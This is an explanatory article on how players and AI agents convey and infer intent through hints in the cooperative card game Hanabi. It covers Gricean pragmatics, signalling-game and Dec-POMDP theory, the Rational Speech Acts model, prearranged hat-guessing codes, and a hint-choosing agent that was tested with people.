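# Communicative intent in Hanabi and other cooperative hidden-information games, and how AI agents acquire it

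## The rules of Hanabi and what communicative intent means

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone can see every hand except their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza published it in 2010, and in 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known prize for board games. Players may not talk about the cards except through hints, which are limited in supply and can include only a colour or a number. Because hints are the main way players learn about their own hands, a good player considers why a partner gave a hint as well as its literal meaning.

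This makes the game a small, countable case of communicative intent, which means choosing a signal to change what a partner believes or does. Stricter definitions also require the partner to recognise this aim. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have published work on Hanabi since 2015, much of it about whether programs can give and read hints this way.

### The rules and the two ways of scoring

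The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a larger game. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, so the maximum score is 25.

On each turn a player must play, discard or hint:

- **Play.** The player puts down a card from their own hand. If it is the next number in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.
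- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, and the team recovers one of its eight information tokens. Nobody may discard while all eight are available.
- **Hint.** The player spends a token, chooses a partner, names one colour or one number, and points to every card in that partner's hand that matches. If "red" picks out one card, the partner also learns that the others are not red.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack also earns back a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the last card is drawn.

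Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, four from completed stacks and up to 17 from discards. Naming both the colour and the number of 25 cards, one card at a time, would take 50 hints. A single hint can cover several cards, but the team still has to play some cards that hints have not fully identified.

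Researchers disagree about what a team scores when it loses its third life. In Bauza's rulebook, *Hanabi*, the players simply lose. Strict scoring counts that loss as 0, while partial scoring lets the team keep its points. A team that has 18 points when it makes its third failed play gets 0 under strict scoring and 18 under partial scoring.

The choice of scoring rule can change the result of a comparison. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) scored the same games both ways. Under strict scoring, people playing with AI partners averaged 7.2 points and pairs of simulated rule-based agents averaged 10.7. Under partial scoring, the averages were 12.1 and 11.7, too close to separate. Strict scoring lowered the average for games with people much more because 57% of those games ended on a third failed play, compared with 26% of the simulated games. A strict score from one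 study is therefore not comparable with a partial score from another.

### What a player infers from "red"

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing. The red stack is at 1, and Bob sees no other red cards in Alice's hand or the discard pile. Alice points to one of Bob's cards and tells him it is red.

Bob cannot see nine of the red cards: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a red 2 would fit on the stack. If Bob uses only the literal content of the hint, meaning what it states under the rules regardless of why Alice gave it, each of the nine is equally likely and his card is playable with probability 2/9. Fukushima and colleagues call the other 7/9 the literal failure probability, which is the chance that a played card fails, computed only from the hints received and the cards in view.

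A human player would usually play the card at once. In the human games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, cards that exactly one hint had pointed to should have failed 41.1% of the time on a literal reading, but they failed 5.5% of the time. The players were mostly experienced and used a site whose community publishes its own system of play, so casual players probably fail more often.

Bob goes from 2/9 to near certainty that his card is the red 2 by considering why Alice gave the hint. She can see his card, knows that he can't, and has used a turn and a token that she could have used for something else. If the card were a red 4, knowing its colour wouldn't help him for several turns, and he might play it by mistake. A spare red 1 would be worthless, so her hint makes most sense if the card is the red 2.

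Alice could plausibly be warning Bob not to discard an irreplaceable card, such as the red 5, which has no second copy. Experienced players have largely resolved this ambiguity by agreeing on conventions. The H-Group, a community that publishes its conventions online, states in its *Summary / Cheat Sheet* that players warn about a 5 by naming its number. They use a colour as a warning only for other cards whose duplicates are all gone. No red card has been discarded here, so an H-Group player would normally read Alice's "red" as a request to play. Bob's inference also saves the team a hint token, because he would have needed a second hint to be certain.

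### Grice on meaning and relevance

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what Alice is doing. On his view, a speaker means something by a signal when she intends it to have some effect on a hearer, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for responding. The signal need not be verbal. Grice's *Meaning* (1957) discusses a bus conductor who rings a bell three times to mean that the bus is full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. The other driver wonders why, realises that she must want him to think his lights are off, and for that reason concludes that they are.

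The third condition excludes some cases that meet the first two. In another of Grice's examples, Herod shows Salome the severed head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to know that he wants this. But the head would convince her whatever Herod intended, so Grice denies that Herod *meant* that John was dead.

Alice's hint has something of both cases in it. The rules oblige her to tell the truth, so Bob can accept that the card is red without a thought for her purposes, much as Salome can accept the evidence of the head. He can't get from there to "play it now" unless he works out what she wanted. Grice's conditions bear on that second step. (Whether an AI agent that gives the same hint has intentions of this kind is a further question.)

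In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) also explained how hearers make the step. He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its shared purpose requires, and he broke this expectation down into maxims. The two that matter most here are "Be relevant" and "Be perspicuous" (be clear). If a driver says she is low on petrol and her passenger replies that there is a station around the corner, she assumes he thinks it is open, because otherwise his remark would be irrelevant. Grice applied the same expectation to actions. Someone helping to mend a car who is asked for four screws should hand over four. He wanted the maxims to cover directing other people's actions as well as informing them, and most hints in Hanabi are meant to direct a partner.

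The scarcity of hints strengthens the expectation that each one is relevant. An idle remark in conversation takes almost no effort, so a hearer who finds no point in it may ignore it, but an idle hint in Hanabi uses up a turn and one of at most 29 chances to hint, and both players know it. Bob also knows roughly what else Alice could have done with the token. If a third player had held a playable blue 1, Alice's decision to tell Bob about his red card instead would have been even stronger evidence.

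The maxim of clarity affects which hint Alice picks. If Bob had held two red cards with only one of them playable, "red" would have pointed to both, and "2" might have been safer. A passenger who has misled the driver about the petrol station can add that he doesn't know whether it is open, but Alice can't add "but don't play it" to her hint. She can only correct the impression it left by using another token on a second hint, which players call a fix clue.

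### Conventions, and who shares them

When players repeat the same reasoning often enough, it becomes a convention, a habit shared by partners that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. A player who posts as ejacob describes several conventions in *An Exercise in Rational Cooperation and Communication*. When a colour hint points to several cards, for example, strangers playing online take it to mean that the newest of them is ready to play. This makes sense because a partner who wanted an older card played could have hinted at it earlier, but players who have learned the convention can follow it without that reasoning.

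An observer can't easily tell whether someone is reasoning or following a habit. Bard and colleagues report that beginners hint at playable cards and trust partly identified ones in their first game, before any habit could have formed. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, remembers casual games at mathematics camps where the players had little strategy but already took a hint to mean "play". These accounts agree, but they are recollections and informal observations, not experiments.

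Players could not work out other conventions on the spot and have to agree on them beforehand. In the hat-guessing system listed in Board Game Arena's player guide, *Gamehelphanabi*, a hint carries information about positions in a hand and has nothing to do with the cards it points to. A newcomer who assumes that hints are relevant in the ordinary way will misread every one.

This is why an AI agent's partners matter so much. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen so far. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, which automatically share its conventions. Cross-play means testing agents together after training them separately, so their conventions may clash.

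### Finesses and informative discards

In the red-card example, the hint was about the card Bob played. Experienced players also use indirect reference, where they hint about one card to get a partner to play a different one. They call the main form a finesse. The H-Group's *The Finesse* explains it with three players and a red stack at 2.

Alice tells Cathy that one of her cards is red. Bob can see that it is the red 4, which can't be played until the red 3 has been. He assumes that Alice hasn't made a mistake, so somebody must have the red 3. Earlier hints haven't marked any card, in his hand or the others', that could be it. He concludes that he is holding it himself and that, by convention, it is his newest card that no hint has marked. He plays that card blind, and it is the red 3. Cathy had every reason to think that her own card was the red 3, but when she sees Bob's play she realises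 that it must be the red 4.

Alice has used one token to get two cards onto the stack, without telling Bob anything about his hand. Bard and colleagues think players could arrive at a finesse without prior agreement, by asking what would make an apparently foolish hint sensible. Bob does seem able to infer this way that he has the missing card, but he needs a convention or a lucky guess to pick it out of his five cards. The move is also risky, because if Bob doesn't understand the hint and discards, Cathy will still believe that she has a red 3, and may play her 4 and lose the team a life.

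The rules of Hanabi require a hint to be literally true but do not restrict what it implies, so players can deliberately give hints with false implications. In a bluff, Alice gives a hint that looks like the start of a finesse, and Bob blindly plays a card that is playable but is not the connecting card he expected. The H-Group calls this telling a "fib", although Alice's hint was literally true.

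A player can also inform a partner by discarding a card instead of giving a hint. In an example from the H-Group's *Level 10*, two hints at the start of the game have told Cathy that one of her cards is a red 1. She could play it for a point, but she discards it. Alice assumes that Cathy is not being careless. Discarding a playable card is harmless when somebody else holds another copy and can play it, so Alice looks for another red 1. She doesn't see one in Bob's hand where the convention would place it, so she plays her own newest unmarked card blind, and it is the red 1. Cathy's discard has no literal content about Alice's hand. Alice can interpret it only by assuming that Cathy had a sensible reason for choosing it. The H-Group doesn't recommend the move for its own sake, since it usually wastes time, but it can be useful for delaying the loss of something more valuable.

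### Why AI researchers took up the game

Bard and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed Hanabi as a test for AI in 2019. By then, programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and two-player poker. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can compute an equilibrium strategy, which neither player can improve on by changing strategy alone, and which guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. There is no such guarantee in Hanabi, because how well a policy does depends on the partner's policy. Some equilibria in Hanabi are also plainly bad. If Alice's hints carry no message, Bob may as well ignore them, and if Bob ignores them, Alice has no reason to put a message in them.

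Learning a way out of this by trial and error is difficult because what a hint means to Bob depends on all the other situations in which Alice would have given it. If she tries a new use for "red" once, he will still read it the old way, and the play will probably fail. She will then conclude that the new use was a bad idea, even if both of them would have done well by adopting it.

The game's other attraction was that it has no separate channel for talk. In many earlier experiments on how agents develop communication, the agents could exchange "cheap talk", messages that used no resources and left the rest of the game unchanged. In Hanabi every signal is also a move. A hint uses up a token, and a discard loses a card. Human players also leak information through where they look or how long they hesitate, and Board Game Arena warns its users that even a question mark in the chat can influence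 the next play. Software can block these leaks, so that an agent can tell its partner more than the literal content of its hints only through its choice of moves.

Bard and colleagues set two challenges. The first was to score well in self-play. A team of copies can do very well at this with an arbitrary code, so an agent doesn't need to work out anybody's intentions from scratch. The second was ad hoc teamwork, which means playing well with an unfamiliar partner of any kind, including a person. For this they suggested letting the agent watch ten games that its new teammates had played among themselves, then putting it into a single game with them, so that the score would depend on how well it recognised what they meant by their moves.

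## Theory: communication as a cooperative game with hidden information

Hanabi mixes signals with ordinary moves, so it is easier to start with a game that has only signals. The philosopher David Lewis described one in *Convention* (1969). Richer models add features such as costs, a sequence of turns, and signals that already have a literal meaning.

### Lewis's signalling game

A sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in. A receiver, who can't see the state, chooses one of two acts, and each act is right in only one state. The sender has two signals, neither of which means anything beforehand. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and 0 if not.

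Suppose Bob's card is either playable or useless, he must play it or discard it, and Alice can wave a striped flag or a plain one. She has four strategies. She can wave stripes for "playable" and plain for "useless", do the reverse, always wave stripes, or always wave plain. Bob also has four strategies. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, tabulates the sixteen combinations. Two always succeed, two always fail and the other twelve succeed half the time. Lewis called the two that always succeed signalling systems. They are the only combinations in which each player would do strictly worse by changing strategy alone.

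Nothing in the game favours one signalling system over the other. Any one-to-one pairing of states with signals works equally well, so the number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of states. With eight states, signals and acts, there are 40,320 codes. Two players who each picked one at random would almost never choose the same code, so they would usually misunderstand each other.

Good codes can differ in more than their labels. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, describe a speaker who guides a listener to a goal on a grid of 25 tiles. The speaker can use four messages, one for each direction ("Go up!"), or 25, one for each tile. Both codes are optimal, but no relabelling turns one into the other. A Hanabi team has a similar choice between hints that mean "play your second card" and hints that mean "your second card is the red 2".

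Lewis wanted to answer the old objection that language cannot rest on convention because people would already need a language to agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet and agree to call a cow a cow. Lewis replied that a convention doesn't require agreement. It requires only that people follow a regularity because they expect others to, and that some other regularity would have served them about as well. *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, but disputes his assumption that a convention needs a group. It argues that one person can have conventions that coordinate her with her later self.

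### The whole game as a Dec-POMDP

Researchers model a full game of Hanabi as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, an agent acts step by step, and the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the agent sees only some evidence about the state. "Decentralised" means several agents, each with its own evidence, choose their actions separately for a shared reward.

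Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the formal definition. Its parts correspond to Hanabi as follows:

| Part of the model | In Hanabi |
|---|---|
| Agents | The two to five players |
| States | All the hands, the stacks, the discard pile, the tokens and lives left, and whose turn it is |
| Actions | Play, discard or hint; players whose turn it isn't can only wait |
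| Transition probabilities | How a move changes the state, including the random draw of a new card |
| Reward | A point for each card added to a stack; strict scoring takes all the points away on the third failed play |
| Observations | Everything on the table except the player's own cards, plus the hints |
| Observation probabilities | What each player sees after each move, which in Hanabi involves no chance |
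| Horizon | The limit on the number of turns |

A joint policy is a set of policies, one per agent, and the problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. In the software that Bard and colleagues released for Hanabi research, an observation includes by default everything earlier hints have literally established, such as which cards are *not* red, so that agents don't have to remember it.

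The definition does not include meaning. A hint or discard is an action that changes what a partner observes, and whatever it means beyond its literal content lies in how the partner's policy responds to it. Cope and McBurney use a variant with separate messages that have no effect on the state of the world, but Hanabi has no such messages.

A single agent with incomplete information can replace its whole history with a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that such summaries are not generally available when there are several agents. Bob's best move depends on his cards and on what Alice will do next, which in turn depends on what she has seen and what she expects of him.

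This makes the problem far harder in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether two or more agents have a joint policy that reaches a given reward is complete for the complexity class nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a two-agent game. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent must name a tile for its square, and the team receives a penalty if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they follow a shared plan that works for every pair of squares. Alice faces a milder version of this problem when she tries out a new use for "red".

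The theorem concerns the hardest problems in a large family, and it doesn't show that Hanabi is one of them. Still, *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) ranks Hanabi's state space among the largest of any Dec-POMDP benchmark. Solving the game exactly isn't practical, so anyone who wants to use the model has to simplify it.

### Do Grice's maxims follow from a shared reward?

Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013) argued in *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory* that agents that share a reward and reason about each other's beliefs should come to follow Grice's maxims without being programmed to, because truthful and relevant messages earn more reward.

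They tested this on a simplified version of the Cards task, a game in which two people explore a maze-like board and talk by text chat. In the simplified version, both agents must reach the square that holds the ace of spades. An agent sees the card only when standing on it, and never sees where its partner is.

The experiment used two agents. ListenerBot treats any message as evidence about where the card is, but ignores its partner's beliefs and never speaks. DialogBot keeps an estimate of what its partner believes and can say that something is at the top, bottom, left, right or middle of the board. The researchers took the meanings of these expressions from transcripts of human games by counting where players were standing when they used them.

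An exact solution was out of reach. The board has 231 squares, so there are more than 12 million ways to place two players and a card. Vogel and colleagues made four approximations:

- They merged squares that people describe in similar terms, which left 16 regions.
- DialogBot assumes that its partner is a ListenerBot, and so doesn't think about DialogBot's beliefs in turn.
- DialogBot doesn't track every sequence of things its partner might have seen. It averages them into one estimate after each step.
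- It predicts its partner's moves as if the partner were certain where the card was.

Together these turn the problem into a single-agent problem, which existing software can solve approximately. The researchers then ran each pairing from 500 random starting positions and counted a run as a success if both agents reached the card within 50 moves.

| Pair | Success | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
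| Two ListenerBots | 84.4% | 19.8 |
| One of each | 87.2% | 17.5 |
| Two DialogBots | 90.6% | 16.6 |

DialogBot usually searched until it found the card and then reported where it was. When the card was in the lower left corner, DialogBot alternated between "left" and "bottom", which got around the limits of its vocabulary. Policies from early in the optimisation sometimes gave a false position for the card or failed to report it. They earned less reward, and the software replaced them as it improved the solution. Vogel and colleagues claim on this basis that the agents are truthful, stay relevant and say enough. They did not test whether agents would also be clear and avoid saying too much, because agents with only five expressions could hardly be unclear or say too much.

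The evidence is good for the claim that truthfulness and relevance can pay for themselves, but weaker on what produced the gain. ListenerBot can't speak at all, so the comparison mostly measures the value of talking. A bot that announced the card's position without modelling its partner's beliefs might have done as well. The agents also started with words whose meanings people had already settled. What emerged was a cooperative way to use a language, and that is closer to Hanabi than to Lewis's game, because Hanabi's rules also supply the literal content. (They enforce truthfulness too, which leaves relevance and informativeness for the players to work out.)

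### The Rational Speech Acts model

DialogBot reasons mainly about what to say. The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, also describes how a listener should interpret a message from a speaker who reasons this way. The model has three steps. In the notation below, *c* is a card, *h* is a hint, P(*c*) is the probability of the card before the hint, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

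- Literal listener: L₀(*c* | *h*) ∝ P(*c*) if *h* is true of *c*, and 0 otherwise.
- Speaker: S₁(*h* | *c*) ∝ exp(α × U(*h*, *c*)).
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(*c* | *h*) ∝ P(*c*) × S₁(*h* | *c*).

The literal listener only rules out cards that the hint contradicts. The speaker knows the card and tends to choose hints with a high value U. The number α sets how strongly she prefers the best hint. When α is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is high she nearly always chooses the best one. The pragmatic listener then infers the card from the hint, giving more weight to cards for which such a speaker would have been likely to give that hint.

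The result depends on U, which in the standard version measures how well the hint would help a literal listener identify the card, minus any cost: U = log L₀(*c* | *h*) − cost. This version barely helps Bob in the red-card example. Suppose Alice can name either the colour or the number of his card, α is 1, both hints cost the same, and the cards in her own hand are left out of the count. If the card is a red 2, a literal Bob would give the right answer a probability of 2/9 after "red" and 2/10 after "2", so Alice says "red" 53% of the time. The figures are the same for a red 3 or a red 4. She says "red" 61% of the time for a red 1 and 36% for the red 5. With these figures in the third equation, Bob's belief that his card is a red 2 stays at 22%. Setting α to 10 raises it only to 23%.

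Bob learns more than the card's color only if he thinks Alice cares what he will do with the card. Suppose he expects her to say "red" with probability 0.9 if the card is playable and 0.1 if it isn't. Of the nine red cards he can't see, the two playable red 2s have a total weight of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the other seven have a total weight of 7 × 0.1 = 0.7. His belief that the card is playable rises from 22% (2/9) to 72% (1.8/2.5).

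Other assumptions about Alice give very different answers:

| Chance of "red" if the card is playable | Chance of "red" if it isn't | Bob's belief that it is playable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 96% |

Only the ratio between the two chances matters, so 0.45 and 0.05 would also give 72%. To be 95% sure, Bob must think the hint is about 67 times as likely for a playable card as for an unplayable one.

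The calculation also measures how much a convention helps. If Alice uses "red" to warn about the red 5 as readily as she uses it to ask for a play, the 5 contributes 0.9 instead of 0.1 and Bob's belief drops to 55%. If they both follow the H-Group's rule of warning about a 5 by its number, the red 5 contributes nothing and his belief is 75%.

Bob could get the figures 0.9 and 0.1 from knowing Alice's conventions or having watched her play, and a trained agent can compute the same kind of update from a policy it has learned. He could also try to derive them from what Alice wants, but that doesn't work if she expects him to read her literally and thinks only about his next turn. A literal Bob wouldn't play a card that has a 2/9 chance of fitting, so she would have no reason to give the hint. She does have a reason if she thinks two hints ahead. "Red" followed by "2" would get a red 2 played,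 while two hints about a red 4 would leave it stuck in his hand. So she should prefer to start with a hint about a playable card, and if Bob can see that she prefers this, he may not need the second hint.

### Planning and inference together

Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018), in *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, built a model that combines this kind of looking ahead with RSA, and tested it on people. In their game, InfoJigsaw, two players see the same few coloured shapes. Each shape has a letter that only one player can see and a digit that only the other can see. The players have to find the shape with a given letter and digit, say B2, by exchanging messages of one or two words. Either player can end the game by clicking on a shape.

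In one example, a square lies between two circles. The player who sees letters finds a B on the square and on the bottom circle, and says "square". Her partner sees that the square's digit isn't 2, so he says "circle". She concludes that the square is wrong, because he would otherwise have clicked it, and she clicks the bottom circle. Part of her evidence is a move he didn't make, as is often the case in Hanabi too.

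In the model, a literal listener takes "circle" to mean only that at least one circle has the correct letter or digit. Speakers choose messages by their expected effect on the final result, looking two actions ahead, and pragmatic listeners assume that speakers do this. Messages can therefore convey more than their literal meaning. In one game, a player says "bottom" and the partner answers "right". A literal listener would give each of the two shapes on the right a 67% chance of having the goal letter, while a pragmatic listener gives the bottom one 94% and the one above it 77%.

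The researchers collected 1,680 games from 168 pairs of online workers and dropped those with rarer words. They then scored the model by the average log-likelihood it gave to each action people took, where higher is better. Removing the pragmatic step lowered the score by 0.21, and making speakers look only one action ahead lowered it by 0.05. A version that remembered only the latest message fitted the games better overall than the full model, but scored 0.15 lower on messages after the third round.

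People's messages therefore fit a model in which listeners consider why a speaker chose her words, and this reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. Planning had a smaller effect, but that may not hold in Hanabi, because these games lasted only about three actions on average and left little to plan. The experiment also cannot show how conventions form, since pairs scored no better in their later games than in their first. It does address two weaknesses that Khani and colleagues saw in earlier work on the Cards task, where the bots could succeed without talking and nobody compared them with people.

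### A prearranged code

Partners who can talk before the game can agree on a code, so they don't need to work out each other's reasons. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox et al., 2015) adapts such a code for five-player Hanabi from a hat puzzle. Five people each wear a red or blue hat, see every hat but their own, and take turns guessing their own colour aloud. By agreement, the first says "blue" if she sees an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. Her guess has an even chance of being right, but it lets all the others work out their own colours.

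In five-player Hanabi, Alice can give each of her four partners a number hint or a colour hint, which makes eight kinds of hint. The team numbers these in advance, with 0 to 3 for a number hint to the first, second, third or fourth player on her left, and 4 to 7 for a colour hint to the same players. It also numbers eight recommendations, with 0 to 3 meaning "play your first, second, third or fourth card" and 4 to 7 meaning "discard" the same cards. Fixed rules determine which recommendation suits a given hand, so everyone who can see the hand assigns it the same number.

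Suppose the four recommendations are 3, 6, 1 and 4. Alice adds them to get 14, divides by 8 and keeps the remainder, 6, so she gives a colour hint to the third player on her left. The fourth player can see the other three hands and works out their recommendations, 3, 6 and 1, which add up to 10. Her own number must be 4, the only number from 0 to 7 that can be added to 10 to give a total with remainder 6, which means she should discard her first card. The other partners work out their own numbers in the same way. The third player's number is 1, which means she should play her second card. If the hint was about red, she should play that card whether or not it is red.

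Alice can name any colour in that player's hand, because the code uses only the kind of hint and who receives it. A choice among eight signals carries three bits, yet each of the four partners gets a separate three-bit recommendation from it, because each already knows the other three numbers.

Cox and colleagues simulated a million games and got an average score of 23.00. A more complicated version, in which the number narrows down what a particular card can be, averaged 24.68 and reached the full 25 points in about three-quarters of games. For comparison, simulated players who cheat by looking at their own cards and then follow simple rules averaged 24.87. Neither legal strategy ever makes a third failed play, so strict and partial scoring give the same results.

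The authors wondered whether any legal strategy could beat the cheating players' average score. Bard and colleagues later reported an average of 24.89 for WTFWThat, a program that adapts the more complicated version to other team sizes. It averaged only 19.45 with two players, where each hint has a single recipient and combining messages gains nothing. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) notes that another adaptation, by Bruno Bouzy, gets excellent results, but only by relaxing the rules to let players give hints that match none of a partner's cards.

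This signalling is extremely efficient, and it does not use the hint's ordinary content. If Bob tried the red-card inference on a partner who used the basic code, he would have to assume that "red" was about as likely for an unplayable card as for a playable one, so his estimate would stay near 2/9.

### Which code will partners reach?

Partners who can't agree on a code beforehand still have to end up with the same one. Lewis thought that people often settle on whichever option stands out. To warn others about quicksand, for example, someone might stand a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger objects that often nothing stands out, and that a scarecrow works as a warning only for people who already see it as representing a person in danger. Both objections are strong against an account of how language began, but weaker in Hanabi, where every player knows the literal content of a hint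 from the rules, and "red" more naturally draws attention to a red card than to any other. The literal content still doesn't settle whether Bob should play the card or keep it.

When some expressions are easier to use than others, one code can also be better than another that is understood equally well. Hasida's *Issues in Communication Game* gives the example "Fred scolded Max. He was angry with the man." Readers take "he" to be Fred. As the subject of the first sentence, Fred is the likelier topic of the next (P₁ > P₂), and "he" is easier to use than "the man" (U₁ > U₂). Speaker and hearer would understand each other equally well if they swapped the two expressions, but using the easier one for the likelier person is better on average by (P₁ − P₂)(U₁ − U₂). Hasida conjectures that natural-language users play equilibria that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off.

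Hasida's theory is of limited use as a guide to Hanabi. A nearly perfect code for five players exists, but the conventions that strangers use online look nothing like it. Hasida could reply that adding modulo 8 is hard and that the theory should count that effort against the code. That is plausible, but then nobody can predict which code players will use without first measuring how hard people find each one.

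Even when a good code exists, partners need to know that they share it. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, prove this for a simplified finesse with only one colour. Alice sees that Bob has a 1 and Cathy has a 2. Her strategy is to tell Cathy about the 2 if Bob has a 1, and otherwise to tell Bob that he has no 1. If Bob knows this strategy, her hint to Cathy lets him deduce that he has a 1. If he doesn't, he can't rule out that she would have given the same hint even if he had no 1, so he learns nothing for certain about his own card. Alice can be sure that the move will work only if she knows that Bob knows her strategy. Real players act on less than certainty, but the proof explains why a finesse is riskier than a direct hint when the partner is a stranger.

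The reasoning can continue to what Bob thinks Alice thinks he knows, and so on without end. Hasida represents this as an infinite tree and suggests that speakers avoid it by pretending that everything relevant is common knowledge. Working models limit the depth of reasoning. DialogBot assumes that its partner doesn't model it in return, and the InfoJigsaw model uses one level of pragmatic reasoning by default. DialogBot still produced relevant messages, and the InfoJigsaw model still predicted human ones, so intent-like behaviour can follow from a shared reward and hidden information without exact nested reasoning.

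The theory can't determine which of the many good codes a partner uses, so an agent's designer has to get that information elsewhere. The most direct way is to write the partner's conventions into the program.

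## Experiments with agents programmed to reason about intent

The earliest published research on Hanabi that Bard and colleagues found is by Hirotaka Osawa, who in 2015 compared fixed-strategy programs with programs that try to recognise their partner's intentions. The latter scored higher, but only in simulated games with other programs. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017) wanted an agent that would play well with people. In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, they based one on two of Grice's maxims, relevance and clarity, and tested it with 224 people.

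They started from one of Osawa's rule-based agents, Outer State, or Outer for short. On each turn Outer does the first of these things that it can:

1. Play a card that it knows is playable.
2. Discard a card that it knows is useless.
3. Give its partner a hint.
4. Discard some other card.

Outer gives hints that add to its partner's knowledge, whether or not the partner can use them yet. This suits a partner who waits until certain, but people often don't wait. In Eger and colleagues' example, a player holds four red cards, none of them playable. The hint "red" would rule out many possibilities, but a person would probably conclude that one of the four was playable, and might play one and lose a life.

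### How the new agent chooses a hint

The agent keeps a table for every card in both hands, listing the 25 combinations of colour and number and how many copies of each the card's holder can't yet account for. A hint sets the count for each combination it excludes to 0, and each copy that comes into the holder's view lowers that combination's count by one.

To find a hint, the agent works through three steps:

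1. It decides what it wants its partner to do with each card. He should play a playable card and discard a useless one. He may discard a card if another copy is still in the deck or in a hand, and he should keep anything else.
2. It predicts his reaction to every legal hint that would tell him something new. If a card that the hint points to could be playable, given what he would then know, the agent predicts that he will play it. If the card couldn't be playable but could be expendable, it predicts a discard. It expects him to leave all his other cards alone.
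3. It compares the predictions with its intentions. It rejects a hint if he would play a card it doesn't want played, or discard one it wants him to play or keep. Otherwise the hint earns 3 points for each intended play, 2 for each useless card he would discard and 1 for each expendable one.

The agent gives the hint with the most points. If none has any, it discards instead.

Suppose Alice is the agent and Bob is a person whose only cards are a red 2, a red 4 and a blue 1. The red stack is at 1, the blue stack is at 3 and the other three are at 2. Nobody has discarded anything, and Bob has had no hints. Alice wants him to play the red 2 and discard the blue 1, which is useless because a blue 1 is already on the table. He may discard the red 4, since there is a second copy.

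| Hint | Points to | Predicted reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | Red 2, red 4 | Plays either, since each could be the red 2 | Rejected |
| "Blue" | Blue 1 | Plays it, since it could be the blue 4 | Rejected |
| "1" | Blue 1 | Discards it, since no 1 is playable | 2 points |
| "2" | Red 2 | Plays it, since it could be the red 2 | 3 points |
| "4" | Red 4 | Plays it, since it could be the blue 4 | Rejected |

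Alice says "2". If Bob took this literally, he would hold on to the card. Ignoring any 2s in Alice's hand, he can't see six of the 2s, and only two of those are red, so his card is playable with probability 1/3. Alice predicts that he will play it anyway, because he expects a hint to be about something he can do now.

An agent that gave Bob as much information as possible would say "red". His three cards could be any of 59,280 ordered combinations of the 40 cards he can't see. "Red" narrows these to 2,232, and "2" to 6,732. But "red" also suggests to Bob that he should play the red 4.

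The prediction rule is crude. It uses no probabilities, so Alice expects Bob to play a card she points to if there is any chance that it fits. It also does not predict which card he would play when she points to several. She would therefore reject "red" even if the red 2 were his newest card and he followed the online convention of playing the newest card that a colour hint points to. Eger and colleagues knew that expert players agree on such conventions but left them out because no convention is universal.

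The agent can't use indirect reference either, because it assumes that a hint about one card never leads Bob to play another. The paper justifies this assumption by arguing that such a hint would be ambiguous and so would break the maxim of clarity. An H-Group player would find the agent easy to understand but rather limited.

### Outer, Intentional and Full

Eger and colleagues tested two versions of their agent against Outer:

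| Agent | How it chooses hints | How it reads hints |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | To add to its partner's knowledge, with random hints as a fallback | Literally |
| Intentional | By the reaction it wants and the reaction it predicts | Literally |
| Full | As Intentional does | As signals to play or discard |

Intentional and Full also choose their discards differently from Outer. They discard the card whose loss they estimate will lower the score least. Calculating this exactly would require considering every possible order of the remaining deck, so they use rules of thumb: a card that will be useful soon is worth more than one that will be useful later, the last copy of a card is worth more than a card with a duplicate, and a hint token is worth half a point.

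Full interprets a hint by applying the second step above to its own hand. If Full were in Bob's position and a person told it "2", it would play the card. When several cards qualify, it chooses playing over discarding and takes the leftmost card.

In a more thorough method, Osawa's agent listed every hand it might be holding, worked out which hint it would have given for each, and ruled out the hands for which that hint differed from the one it received. This is close to what the pragmatic listener does in the Rational Speech Acts model. Eger and colleagues judged the method too slow for a game with a person.

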